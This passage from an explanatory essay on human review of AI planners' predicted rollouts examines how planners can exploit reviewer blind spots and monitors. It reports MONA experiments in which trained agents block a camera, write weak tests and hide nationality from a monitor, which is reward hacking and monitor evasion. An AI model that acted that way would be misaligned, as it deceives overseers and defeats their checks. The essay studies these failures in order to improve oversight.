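ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that examines why the model predicts a reassuring picture. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond stayed put and find an explanation, inside the model, for why it appears on camera, which is usually that light keeps bouncing off the same undisturbed object. For a new plan, they would check whether this explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a robber swaps in a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies, so they would flag the plan.

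ARC suggests testing this in a small grid world. Two cameras detect the colour of what is in front of them, and a pressure plate measures the weight of what is on top. A robot can push rocks and the diamond around for 200 steps before a robber wakes up. A good detector would favour plans that trap the robber over plans that put objects of the right colour and weight in the right places. ARC had not yet settled what counts as an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible.

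### Outside the frame and after the end

Ordinary previews also leave things out. A preview from the delivery robot's front camera doesn't show the cyclist who swerves behind it. Nor does a preview show what happens after the rollout ends. Suppose a nine-minute rollout accurately predicts that the robot will go through a garden gate at minute 4 and reach the door at minute 9. The planner leaves the gate open because closing it would take an extra minute, and at minute 15 the family's dog runs out into the road.

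Omissions of this kind consistently bias which plans are selected. The evaluator lowers a plan's score for the minute it takes to close the gate but not for what happens at minute 15, after the rollout ends, so the planner favors plans that delay bad consequences until then. It also favors plans whose bad consequences occur outside the frame.

A reviewer who sees an open gate can sometimes predict what happens after the rollout ends, because most people know that a dog may go through it. Designers can also extend the rollout, although prediction errors grow with its length. If they show the reviewer ten more minutes that the planner does not score, the planner will not have selected the plan for looking good in those minutes. The preview is then more likely to show the dog, provided the world model can predict what dogs do.

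### What a 5% error rate does to approvals

Suppose a reviewer approves only 5% of the bad plans they see. That sounds safe, but if a planner submits ten bad plans and the reviewer judges each independently, the chance of at least one approval is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

After 45 bad plans it is 90%.

The share of approved plans that are bad also depends on how many good plans the reviewer gets to see. Let $g$ be the fraction of proposals that are good, $p$ the chance that a good plan passes and $q$ the chance that a bad one does. Then

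$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{(1-g)\,q}{(1-g)\,q + g\,p}.$$

The table uses $p = 95\%$ and $q = 5\%$ throughout.

| Good plans among proposals | Bad plans among approvals |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 84% |

In the last row, the 10,000 proposals include 100 good plans and 9,900 bad ones, and the reviewer approves 95 of the good plans and 495 of the bad ones. To reduce the share of approved plans that are bad to 5%, the reviewer would have to approve only about one in 2,000 bad plans.

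A reviewer who catches 95% of bad plans may still be wrong about most of the plans they approve. The share of approved plans that are bad is the figure to use when adding up the failure rates of the five conditions, and it depends on more than the reviewer's skill.

More search by the planner can also raise the share of approved plans that are faulty. In the canal example, 63% of the chosen plans drive into the water when the planner compares 1,000 candidates. If the reviewer misses 5% of those plans, about 8% of approved plans end in the canal. With 9,000 candidates, nearly every proposal is a canal route, and the share rises above 98% even though the reviewer still misses only 5% of them. The same calculation applies to any fault that the reviewer misses 5% of the time, though a reviewer who knows the town would miss fewer canal routes.

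### Trying again after a rejection

A planner that ignores the reviewer's verdict and submits another random plan doesn't raise the chance that an approved plan is bad. If one plan in a hundred is good, the planner gets an approval after about 17 submissions on average, and the approved plan has the same 84% chance of being bad.

Repeated attempts are most dangerous when the reviewer's mistakes come from lapses of attention, because each submission then has a separate chance of being wrongly approved. If the mistakes come from a fixed blind spot, ten nearly identical plans will all get the same verdict, so the chance that any of them passes is about 5%, compared with 40% if the judgements were independent.

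Fixed blind spots are a bigger problem when the planner learns from the verdicts. Suppose bad plans come in twenty equally common kinds, and the reviewer always misses one kind and always catches the others. If the planner submits bad plans at random, each has a 5% chance of passing, however many it submits. A planner that drops each kind after a rejection finds the missed one within 20 submissions, and after 10.5 on average. It can then submit that kind every time, which would raise the reviewer's error rate on the plans they see from 5% to 100%.

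A planner can learn to favor plans that look good to the reviewer even if nobody designed it to deceive. Designers have good reason to use the reviewer's verdicts, since a planner that ignores them will keep proposing the schoolyard route. But a rejection without a reason doesn't show what was wrong with the plan. If the reviewer rejects a route because the preview shows a crowd, the planner could learn to avoid all crowds or only those that appear in previews. A stated reason, such as "keep away from children", rules out the second lesson if the designers can turn it into a constraint on the world model's predicted states.

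The planner may not need to submit plans to learn which ones the reviewer would approve. It can test candidates internally with a network that predicts the reviewer's verdicts, like the evaluators that learn from people's choices between clips. If the reviewer would approve 5% of bad plans, about 15 of 300 bad candidates would pass, and a good enough network could pick them out before the reviewer has seen any plans.

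### Aiming at approval

Some alignment researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent that aims to have its plans rated highly. Any rating procedure makes mistakes, and when the space of plans is large enough, some of the highest ratings will be mistakes. Such an agent has no reason to prefer a good plan to a bad one with a higher rating, so it ends up searching for the procedure's mistakes. Relying on smarter raters is a strange design, because one part of the system then looks for errors while another tries to prevent them.

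The argument depends on the difference between an agent that aims at diamonds and one that aims at people's assessment of how many diamonds a plan will produce. The first can use the assessment as evidence and would discard a plan if it learned that the plan had fooled the assessors, whereas the second would count that plan as a success.

The objection is to searching for the highest possible rating. It doesn't apply to a person who thinks of three plans, asks how good each one seems and picks the best. It is also much weaker when there are only a few possible actions, because someone can check the rating of each one beforehand.

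Defenders of rating plans reply that the alternative has a similar weakness. Suppose designers try to train an agent to care about diamonds directly, but accidentally reward it for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. The agent may then pursue pictures of diamonds as energetically as an agent whose plans are rated pursues high ratings. Every approach has to get information about what is good from people, and that information can get distorted. Defenders also say that the rating procedure only has to be good enough that the particular agent whose plans are rated can't find its mistakes.

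Critics answer that an agent aiming at high ratings is searching for flaws in the ratings, while an agent with slightly wrong values isn't searching for the flaws in those values. They add that designers of the rating-driven agent must both build a sound rating procedure and get the agent to aim at it. Defenders think the size of the errors matters more than the number of places they can occur. That seems to be the real disagreement, and neither side has measured the errors in a working system.

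Paul Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writes that there is probably no reward function he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter as the agent does.

Plans selected for looking good to the reviewer are less of a risk when a human only approves or rejects the final plan than when the agent aims at approval. The planner picks the plan that its own evaluator scores highest, and the reviewer sees only that plan. It may still be bad, but the planner didn't pick it for its ability to win the reviewer's approval. This protection weakens if designers train the planner on the reviewer's verdicts or let it consult a model of the reviewer.

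The reviewer's check also weakens if the evaluator scores the same pictures that the reviewer sees. This makes the preview faithful, but it also means the planner has picked, from all its candidates, the plan that looks best in those pictures. If the same things fool both the evaluator and the reviewer, the check adds little.

### Judging a plan cleverer than its reviewer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin*, an essay last revised in 2025, that reviewing plans can't make a very powerful AI safe to use. He says people can't foresee what the AI will propose, because it searches options they don't consider. He adds that its actions take effect in a world nobody fully understands, and that people can't work out the results of the plans most worth having, because those plans rely on facts people don't know. He concludes that if people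 can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

His example is an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century who saw the design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they have never heard of.

A predicted rollout partly solves this problem. If the preview shows a room getting cooler, the medieval reviewer can judge whether a cool room is desirable without understanding the machine. But they couldn't tell whether the prediction was correct, and they wouldn't know to ask about a refrigerant leak, which the preview might not show. With a rollout, the reviewer doesn't have to predict the consequences but does have to trust the world model and the display.

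Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns plans powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, and it has little bearing on a parcel robot. Even for such plans, Christiano considers the conclusion "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field of research and development.

In arithmetic, an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check that they work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth sees the ease of checking as his main disagreement with Christiano. He argues that the intuition that checking is easy comes from problems in the class computer scientists call NP. These are roughly the problems whose solutions are quick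 to check, so examples from that class can't show that checking is easy in general.

Some claims about a plan are easier to check than others. Checking that the robot reaches the door is easy, like checking that a path drawn through a maze gets to the other side. Checking that nothing on the way harms anyone is more like showing that a maze has no way through, which may require exploring all of it. A reviewer who finds a fault can usually confirm it quickly, but finding no fault is convincing only if the search was thorough.

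A second AI system could help by looking for faults and pointing to a particular one, such as the open gate, for the reviewer to confirm. This would widen the search without requiring the reviewer to do all of it. But when the second system reports no faults, the reviewer has to judge how well it searched, which may be as hard as judging the plan.

Reviewers can also reject good plans. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder but recognised as brilliant after the game. An expert asked to approve the move beforehand would probably have rejected it.

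### Approving each step for its foresight

One way to let verdicts shape an agent's behaviour is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method proposed by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). It rewards each step for what an overseer expects it to lead to, and never for what actually happens later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at step $i$, the action with the best total of present and future rewards,

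$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA keeps only the present step and adds the overseer's approval:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

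The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone. In one experiment, which resembles the vault, an agent in a grid world has to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn 2 points. Ignoring discounting, this gives a higher total unless it takes at least 100 extra steps.

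Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, but ordinary training gives it credit for the second box, so the agent learns to block the camera. The MONA agent gets no such credit and pushes in a single box as intended. Farquhar and colleagues made this easier by computing the approval from a policy that already behaved well. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to take more future rewards into account to do the task well.

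The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced correct tests that were too simple, and code that passed them without solving the full problem. With the same rewards, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to be a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it.

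In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted the right answer 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

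The hidden signal in the loan result was real, but the monitor's penalty probably did little to produce it, so the result is less clear evidence of a model learning to evade a monitor than it seems. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still didn't mention it. They think the model was already reluctant to do so before training began.

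### When approval depends on a simulated outcome

Another version of the loan experiment is close to reviewing predicted rollouts. Instead of having each summary rated, Farquhar and colleagues simulated its effect. They gave it to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step, but the hidden use of nationality came back because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model.

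They therefore advise the overseer to base approval on whether a step seems sensible, without observing its consequences. In their ranking of ways to construct approval, letting the AI finish the task in a simulator and judging the result comes near the bottom. A perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulation leaves out.

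This doesn't rule out showing rollouts to a reviewer at an approval gate. The loan agent learned to steer the simulation because its results were the training signal. If designers keep the reviewer's verdicts out of training, a bad plan that looks good in simulation can still be approved, but the approval won't teach the agent to produce more like it. Liang and colleagues propose using simulated outcomes in training, by showing overseers the simulated results of an AI's answers to discourage flattery. Farquhar and colleagues cite this proposal but expect judging without hindsight, combined with other methods against flattery, to be safer for future superhuman systems.

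MONA doesn't prevent an agent from getting undeserved approval in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write the expected test outputs into its code. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent keeps an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by convincing a rater that the action will turn out well. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because it may reduce performance. An agent would have difficulty learning a move like AlphaGo's, for example, if the move had to look sensible to people beforehand.

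How much MONA helps depends on the size of a step, which should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. An approval gate for complete plans treats the whole plan as one step. If the reviewer approves or rejects the delivery robot's 11-minute journey as a whole, that decision also covers a detour at minute 2 that matters only because of what it makes possible at minute 8. If each stage needed separate approval, the detour would have to make sense by itself, but the reviewer would have many more decisions to make.

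## How well people judge a displayed plan

A person has to judge each stage of a plan, however finely designers divide it. An approval gate works only if that person rejects bad plans and approves good ones, and few studies have measured whether people do either. Most studies ask people whether they trust a system, and some test whether they understand it.

Trusting a plan, understanding it and noticing that it is bad don't always go together. A clear line on the map may make a reviewer trust a delivery robot. A reviewer who knows that the robot avoids road crossings understands why its route leads to a schoolyard. Either reviewer could still approve the route because they forgot that the children are on their break.

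A reviewer can judge a higher share of plans correctly and still approve more bad ones. Suppose a reviewer sees 80 good plans and 20 bad ones, and approves 64 of the good and 10 of the bad. A more polished display makes the reviewer more trusting, and approvals rise to 76 good plans and 16 bad ones. The reviewer now judges 80 plans correctly instead of 74, but approves six more bad ones. A study of plan review therefore needs to report the approval rates for good and bad plans separately.

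### Trust in the planned path

In 2022, Mark Colley and colleagues compared displays of what an automated car detects, predicts and plans to do. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that study found showing the car's planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental load.

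A planned path is often bad only because of where other people and vehicles will be. A path across a junction can look fine until the reviewer sees that a van will reach the same spot at the same time. Showing the planned path alone may therefore reassure reviewers without giving them enough information to judge it, but the extra information they need takes effort to read.

In the 2026 study, Colley and colleagues tuned such displays over three days with 74 people online. The display had 16 adjustable settings, such as whether to draw the planned path and how transparent to make it. For some participants, an algorithm proposed a design, collected ratings and proposed another, for up to 20 rounds on the first day. The researchers report that continuing this process on later days improved the ratings for trust, perceived safety, mental load and the other qualities they measured.

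That is a sensible way to design a comfortable ride, but every target was a subjective rating. If hiding the other cars' predicted paths lowers mental load, optimizing for these ratings favors hiding them, even though the passenger is then less likely to spot a collision. Tuning an approval display this way would favor designs that make the reviewer feel safe.

Lower trust can accompany better oversight. In a 2013 study that Colley and colleagues describe, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers bars representing the car's uncertainty. The drivers trusted the automation less but took control sooner. In another 2013 study, Beller and colleagues found that a simple uncertainty symbol raised trust.

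Some researchers treat reduced vigilance as a success, which may be reasonable for a driver with other work to do but would be a lapse in a reviewer. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, put 30 drivers in a simulator and gave them the side task of finding the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. The car either gave no information about stopped vehicles ahead, announced them, or announced them and suggested what to do. More information raised trust and improved performance on the side task. The researchers counted looking at the road less and waiting longer before taking over as signs of trust.

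Showing a prediction doesn't always increase trust. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, showed 340 American drivers videos of an automated car in six uncertain situations. One kind of explanation named what the car had detected, another added what it meant, and the fullest also predicted what could happen next. Trust and mental workload were both highest with the second kind. The researchers also tested understanding by pausing the videos to ask what was in front of the car and what would need attention next. The last question is fairly close to what a reviewer has to do.

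### Vague explanations in a car that misreads the road

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when explanations reveal that a car has misread its surroundings. Each of 39 people took three simulated rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality headset, while the car announced what it detected and the reasons for its actions. On two of the rides the announcements were specific, such as "van ahead on my lane". One of the 22 announcements was wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 on the other. On the remaining ride, the car used vague words, calling a traffic light a "traffic sign" and a motorbike a "vehicle".

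Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 after each ride. They could also press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The last column shows how many people called the explanations implausible in their written comments.

| Ride | Felt safe | Anxious | Wanted to take over | Button presses | Called it implausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 | 5 |
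| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 | 3 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 | 25 |

The vague wording was designed to hide faults. The car says "vehicle" whether it detects a van or a bus, and "traffic sign" whether it detects a red light or a green one, so mixing up either pair would not show. Confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist would still show, because the car calls pedestrians "road users" and cyclists "vehicles". Omeiza and colleagues did not set the number of perception errors on the vague ride, so their results don't show how people react to a known number of hidden faults.

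According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but the paper's own tests don't support this. Safety scores were almost the same for the ride with vague explanations and the ride with mostly accurate ones. The vague ride and the ride with half-wrong explanations differed by one point, which was not significant. Anxiety was significantly higher on the half-wrong ride than on either of the others. The wish to take over was significantly higher on the half-wrong ride than on the vague one, but not significantly higher than on the mostly accurate one.

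People noticed the mistakes, since 25 of the 39 called the half-wrong explanations implausible. They could hear "cyclist" and see a pedestrian through the windscreen, but someone reviewing a predicted rollout can't see the future to check it against. The errors also never affected the driving, so there was no bad plan to catch. The passengers' anxiety was reasonable, given that the car misidentified half of what it announced, but it didn't help them tell safe manoeuvres from dangerous ones.

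### Explanations that corrected a driver's expectations

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested understanding more directly, and in a real car. Their planner chooses among 146 candidate paths. Normally, a network turns an internal vector $z_i$ for each path straight into a score. Their method, CW-Net, inserts a step that people can read:

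$$r_i = R(C(z_i)).$$

Here $C$ estimates the probabilities of named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and $R$ computes the path's score $r_i$ from those probabilities alone, so the displayed concepts faithfully show what the choice depends on. But they are often wrong about the road. Averaged over the concepts, only 23% of the detections were correct. Driving performance in simulation stayed within 1% of the original planner's.

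A safety driver took the car onto closed courses and private lots, where three situations showed what the explanations could add.

In one case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the cause. The display pointed to nearby parked cars instead, and when the driver moved the car away from them, it set off. For this test, Kenny and colleagues used a variant in which the concepts ran alongside the planner without affecting its choice, so the explanation was less certain to be faithful.

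In another case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The display showed a spike for "approaching stopped vehicle", although the road ahead was empty. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again.

The third case comes closest to a person catching a bad plan. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the concept display kept showing the cyclist concept below 1%. The driver noticed and began engaging self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car each time. The dashboard showed the planned path throughout, but the driver was presumably watching the cyclist. Without the concept display, several safe stops would have looked like good evidence that the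 planner recognised cyclists.

Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of these situations to 120 people online. One group saw the CW-Net explanations, while the other read only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. Both groups rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. This difference of 1.58 standard deviations is very large for a study of this kind.

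The result shows that people accepted a better account when the screen displayed one. A false explanation might also have lowered their agreement, but nobody tested that. The participants also did not have to predict what the car would do next or decide whether to let it drive. The road tests are stronger evidence of useful understanding because the driver could act on an explanation and see what happened, but they involved very few events.

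### Plausible plans from software agents

Agents that work on a computer often write their plans in words, so it is easy to ask people to review them before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using such an agent in a simulated environment for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and making a credit-card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied how involved users were in the planning and the execution.

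Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the results. It did not make people better at trusting the agent's correct results and distrusting its wrong ones. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people. Involvement also increased mental load, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse on some tasks. The benefit came from people changing plans, so a gate that offers only "approve" and "reject" might lose much of it.

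*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how people miss errors. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan before starting and lets the user edit it.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Reviewing the plan more carefully would probably not have helped, because "find the youth price" is a good step and the mistake arose when the agent tried to carry it out.

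Some participants also changed what they wanted once they saw the results, for example by adding dishes to an order after reading the menu. A person reviewing a plan has to decide before seeing the results.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants judged whether the answer was correct, and could also say there wasn't enough information.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
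| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each design had its own tasks, which may explain some of the differences. But the participants' reasons fit the pattern, since those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart shows the process best, and a sound process can contain a badly executed step. This is worrying for plan review because a plan consists entirely of process.

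In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance.

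On average, participants using the original interface accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers and rejected two right ones. With the new interface, they still accepted 11 wrong answers but rejected no right ones. Those four percentage points therefore came from accepting more right answers, and the checklist did not help participants catch more errors overall.

The new interface made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old interface. The difference is 0.85 standard deviations, but there were few such cases, so the plausible range is from almost zero to 1.88. The green ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. People who found an error did so slightly faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds instead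 of 271.

Participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, or 46%, whereas the earlier calculation about approved plans assumed that reviewers approve 5% of bad ones. If nine in ten proposals are good, and a reviewer approves all of those and 46% of the bad ones, about 5% of the approved plans will be bad, compared with 0.6% in that calculation. The 46% is a rough figure, and the tasks were deliberately hard to check. But the participants were judging finished work, with screenshots of what the agent had done, while a reviewer of a plan would have only the prediction.

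Designers can also have the agent ask for confirmation during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that schedules these requests to minimise the total time. To test whether the schedule improves efficiency and user experience, the researchers compared checks along the way with a single check at the end, in simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They planted mistakes that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

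The value of such a schedule depends on people noticing errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a task has six steps of two minutes each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2 in 10% of runs. Finding the mistake at the end means redoing five steps, while finding it immediately means redoing one, which saves eight minutes. A check after step 2 therefore saves 48 seconds per run on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes 30 seconds. If the person notices only half the mistakes, the average saving falls to 24 seconds, which is less than the check takes. Time is the wrong measure for a step that nobody can undo, such as a payment.

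### Asking which future is more realistic

People may do better when the fault violates everyday physics. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) argue in *RENEW* that anyone can spot an object passing through a wall, even without the expertise to show what should have happened. They propose using such judgements to repair a world model.

How well people judge a rollout depends on the question they are asked. Suppose two rollouts lead through a maze to the same goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, and the other takes three by passing through a wall. A reviewer asked which is better may choose the shorter one, and training on that answer would reward the planner for exploiting the prediction error. Asking which is more realistic should lead the reviewer to choose the longer one.

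The answers train the world model itself. For a rollout $\sigma$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its sequence of states:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the model's probability for the next state. The method treats the chance that a person finds $\sigma$ more realistic than $\sigma'$ as

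$$P(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma) - \ell(\sigma'))}}.$$

For example, suppose the model gives a robot walking into a wall a 60% chance of passing through and a 20% chance of stopping. Under the formula, the probability that a person prefers passing through is $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75\%$. When a person picks stopping instead, training lowers the probability the model gives to passing through.

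In small puzzle worlds, a world model learning from such answers alone needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy it reached when trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. At ten seconds each, those comparisons would take a person nearly 2,800 hours.

RENEW needs far fewer comparisons because it starts with a trained model and collects them mostly from situations where several versions of the model disagree. With 1,600 comparisons, or about four and a half hours of work, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10 by 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. In the largest maze, 20 by 20, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with random situations. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while random comparisons made it slightly worse.

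A program, rather than a person, answered all of these questions by choosing whichever prediction was closer to the true next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with human labels. As evidence that people could make these judgements, they cite research on infants' expectations about solid objects and a benchmark in which people made 67,000 judgements of generated videos. This makes it likely that people would notice a robot passing through a wall. It is much weaker evidence that they could match the program on subtle errors, such as whether a pushed block slides 30 centimetres or 34. The experiments measured the model's predictions and its uncertainty, but did not test whether a planner stopped exploiting the model.

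The question about realism could still be useful at an approval gate. A reviewer asked only whether a plan is "good" may overlook an impossible shortcut because the result is attractive. The reviewer might notice the shortcut more easily if asked separately whether the predicted events could happen and whether they would be acceptable.

Tian and colleagues found that many failing plans have realistic predictions. A locked gate or a muddy towpath is also physically possible, so asking reviewers whether a prediction looks realistic would do little to catch such problems, though it would help with the vanishing fireballs in Doom.

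### From trust ratings to miss rates

The evidence supports giving people some narrower tasks. An explanation can correct a driver's mistaken belief about why a car stopped, and passengers notice when a spoken description contradicts the scene they see. Users can improve some flawed plans by editing them. People checking finished computer work can find errors, but they missed nearly half in the only study where misses can be counted.

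None of these studies had people approve or reject a planner's predicted rollout and then compared their verdicts with what happened when the plan was carried out. The studies also didn't test whether people can judge a set of limits within which an agent may replan, or several branches of a contingency plan. Either task may be easier or harder than judging a single path.

A direct test would use plans that a planner had selected. People would judge each plan before execution, and the researchers would then run every plan, including the rejected ones, in an accurate simulator. The share of bad plans should also be realistic. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, but people may look for errors less carefully when 99 plans in 100 are fine.

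Such a test would need many bad plans. If reviewers caught all of 60 bad plans, and their judgements were independent, their true miss rate could still be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level. In the earlier calculation, reviewers could miss no more than one bad plan in 2,000 when only 1% of proposals were good. Showing that they meet that limit would take about 6,000 bad plans without a miss.

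## Checking a plan with evidence from outside the planner

A reviewer who sees only a preview has to judge the plan by the same prediction the planner used to choose it. On Tian and colleagues' Wall task, that prediction was almost useless for telling working plans from failing ones. Reviewers can do better if they also have evidence that the planner's search could not influence, such as a photograph of the ground, results from a different simulator or a record of how earlier plans turned out.

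A check is useful to the extent that good plans pass it more often than bad ones. Suppose four plans in five are good, so the odds that a plan is good are 4 to 1. If 95% of good plans and 95% of bad plans look fine in the preview, a fine-looking preview leaves those odds unchanged. If a plan instead passes a check that 95% of good plans but only 20% of bad ones pass, the odds rise to 19 to 1.

### Two drives on Mars

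On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can steer it live. Human drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) normally study the terrain, mark a line of waypoints and send the whole route.

For these drives, Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers then ran the commands through their own simulation of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables.

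The published accounts differ on the simulation's purpose. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says it was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. If it mainly tested compatibility, passing it would provide little evidence about the terrain.

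Anthropic also says that the drivers divided the route more precisely in a narrow corridor, because ground-level images that Claude had not seen gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side. Sand can end a mission, as it did when the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again.

Anthropic is the only source for this change, and it has an interest in how well its model did. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data human planners use, which is hard to reconcile with the AI's lack of ground-level images. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* fits Anthropic's account better, because its map of the second drive marks an opening stretch that the drivers set themselves from the rover's pictures.

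Neither account credits the simulation with finding a fault. The only correction described in detail came from the photographs.

The drivers approved a list of waypoints and a set of limits rather than an exact path. The rover's self-driving software steers around obstacles between waypoints, but it may only choose routes inside areas called keep-in zones. NASA describes the rover's actual track on the second drive as "very closely matching" the planned one.

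The drivers had more evidence than someone who only watches a planner's predicted rollout. They tested the route in their own simulator, and both accounts place that test after the planning, so Claude had not searched for a route that would do well in it. They also had pictures that Claude lacked, and they had time, because a parked rover is in no danger while people think. A passenger watching a car's planned path has none of these advantages.

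Two successful drives show that the procedure is feasible, but not how often it catches errors. Even if 78% of such routes failed, two in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. The drives also had no comparison group, such as routes that drivers had planned over the same ground. Nobody drove the unedited route, so we don't know whether the ripples would have trapped the rover or made no difference.

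### Re-simulating the plan in a second model

Engineers can copy the Mars arrangement by running the chosen plan in a simulator that the planner never used. In the earlier example, the true values of plans and the planner's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest predicted value out of 100 candidates has an average predicted value of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. A second simulator whose errors are the same size as the planner's but independent of them would predict 1.77 for that plan on average, because the search didn't select for its errors.

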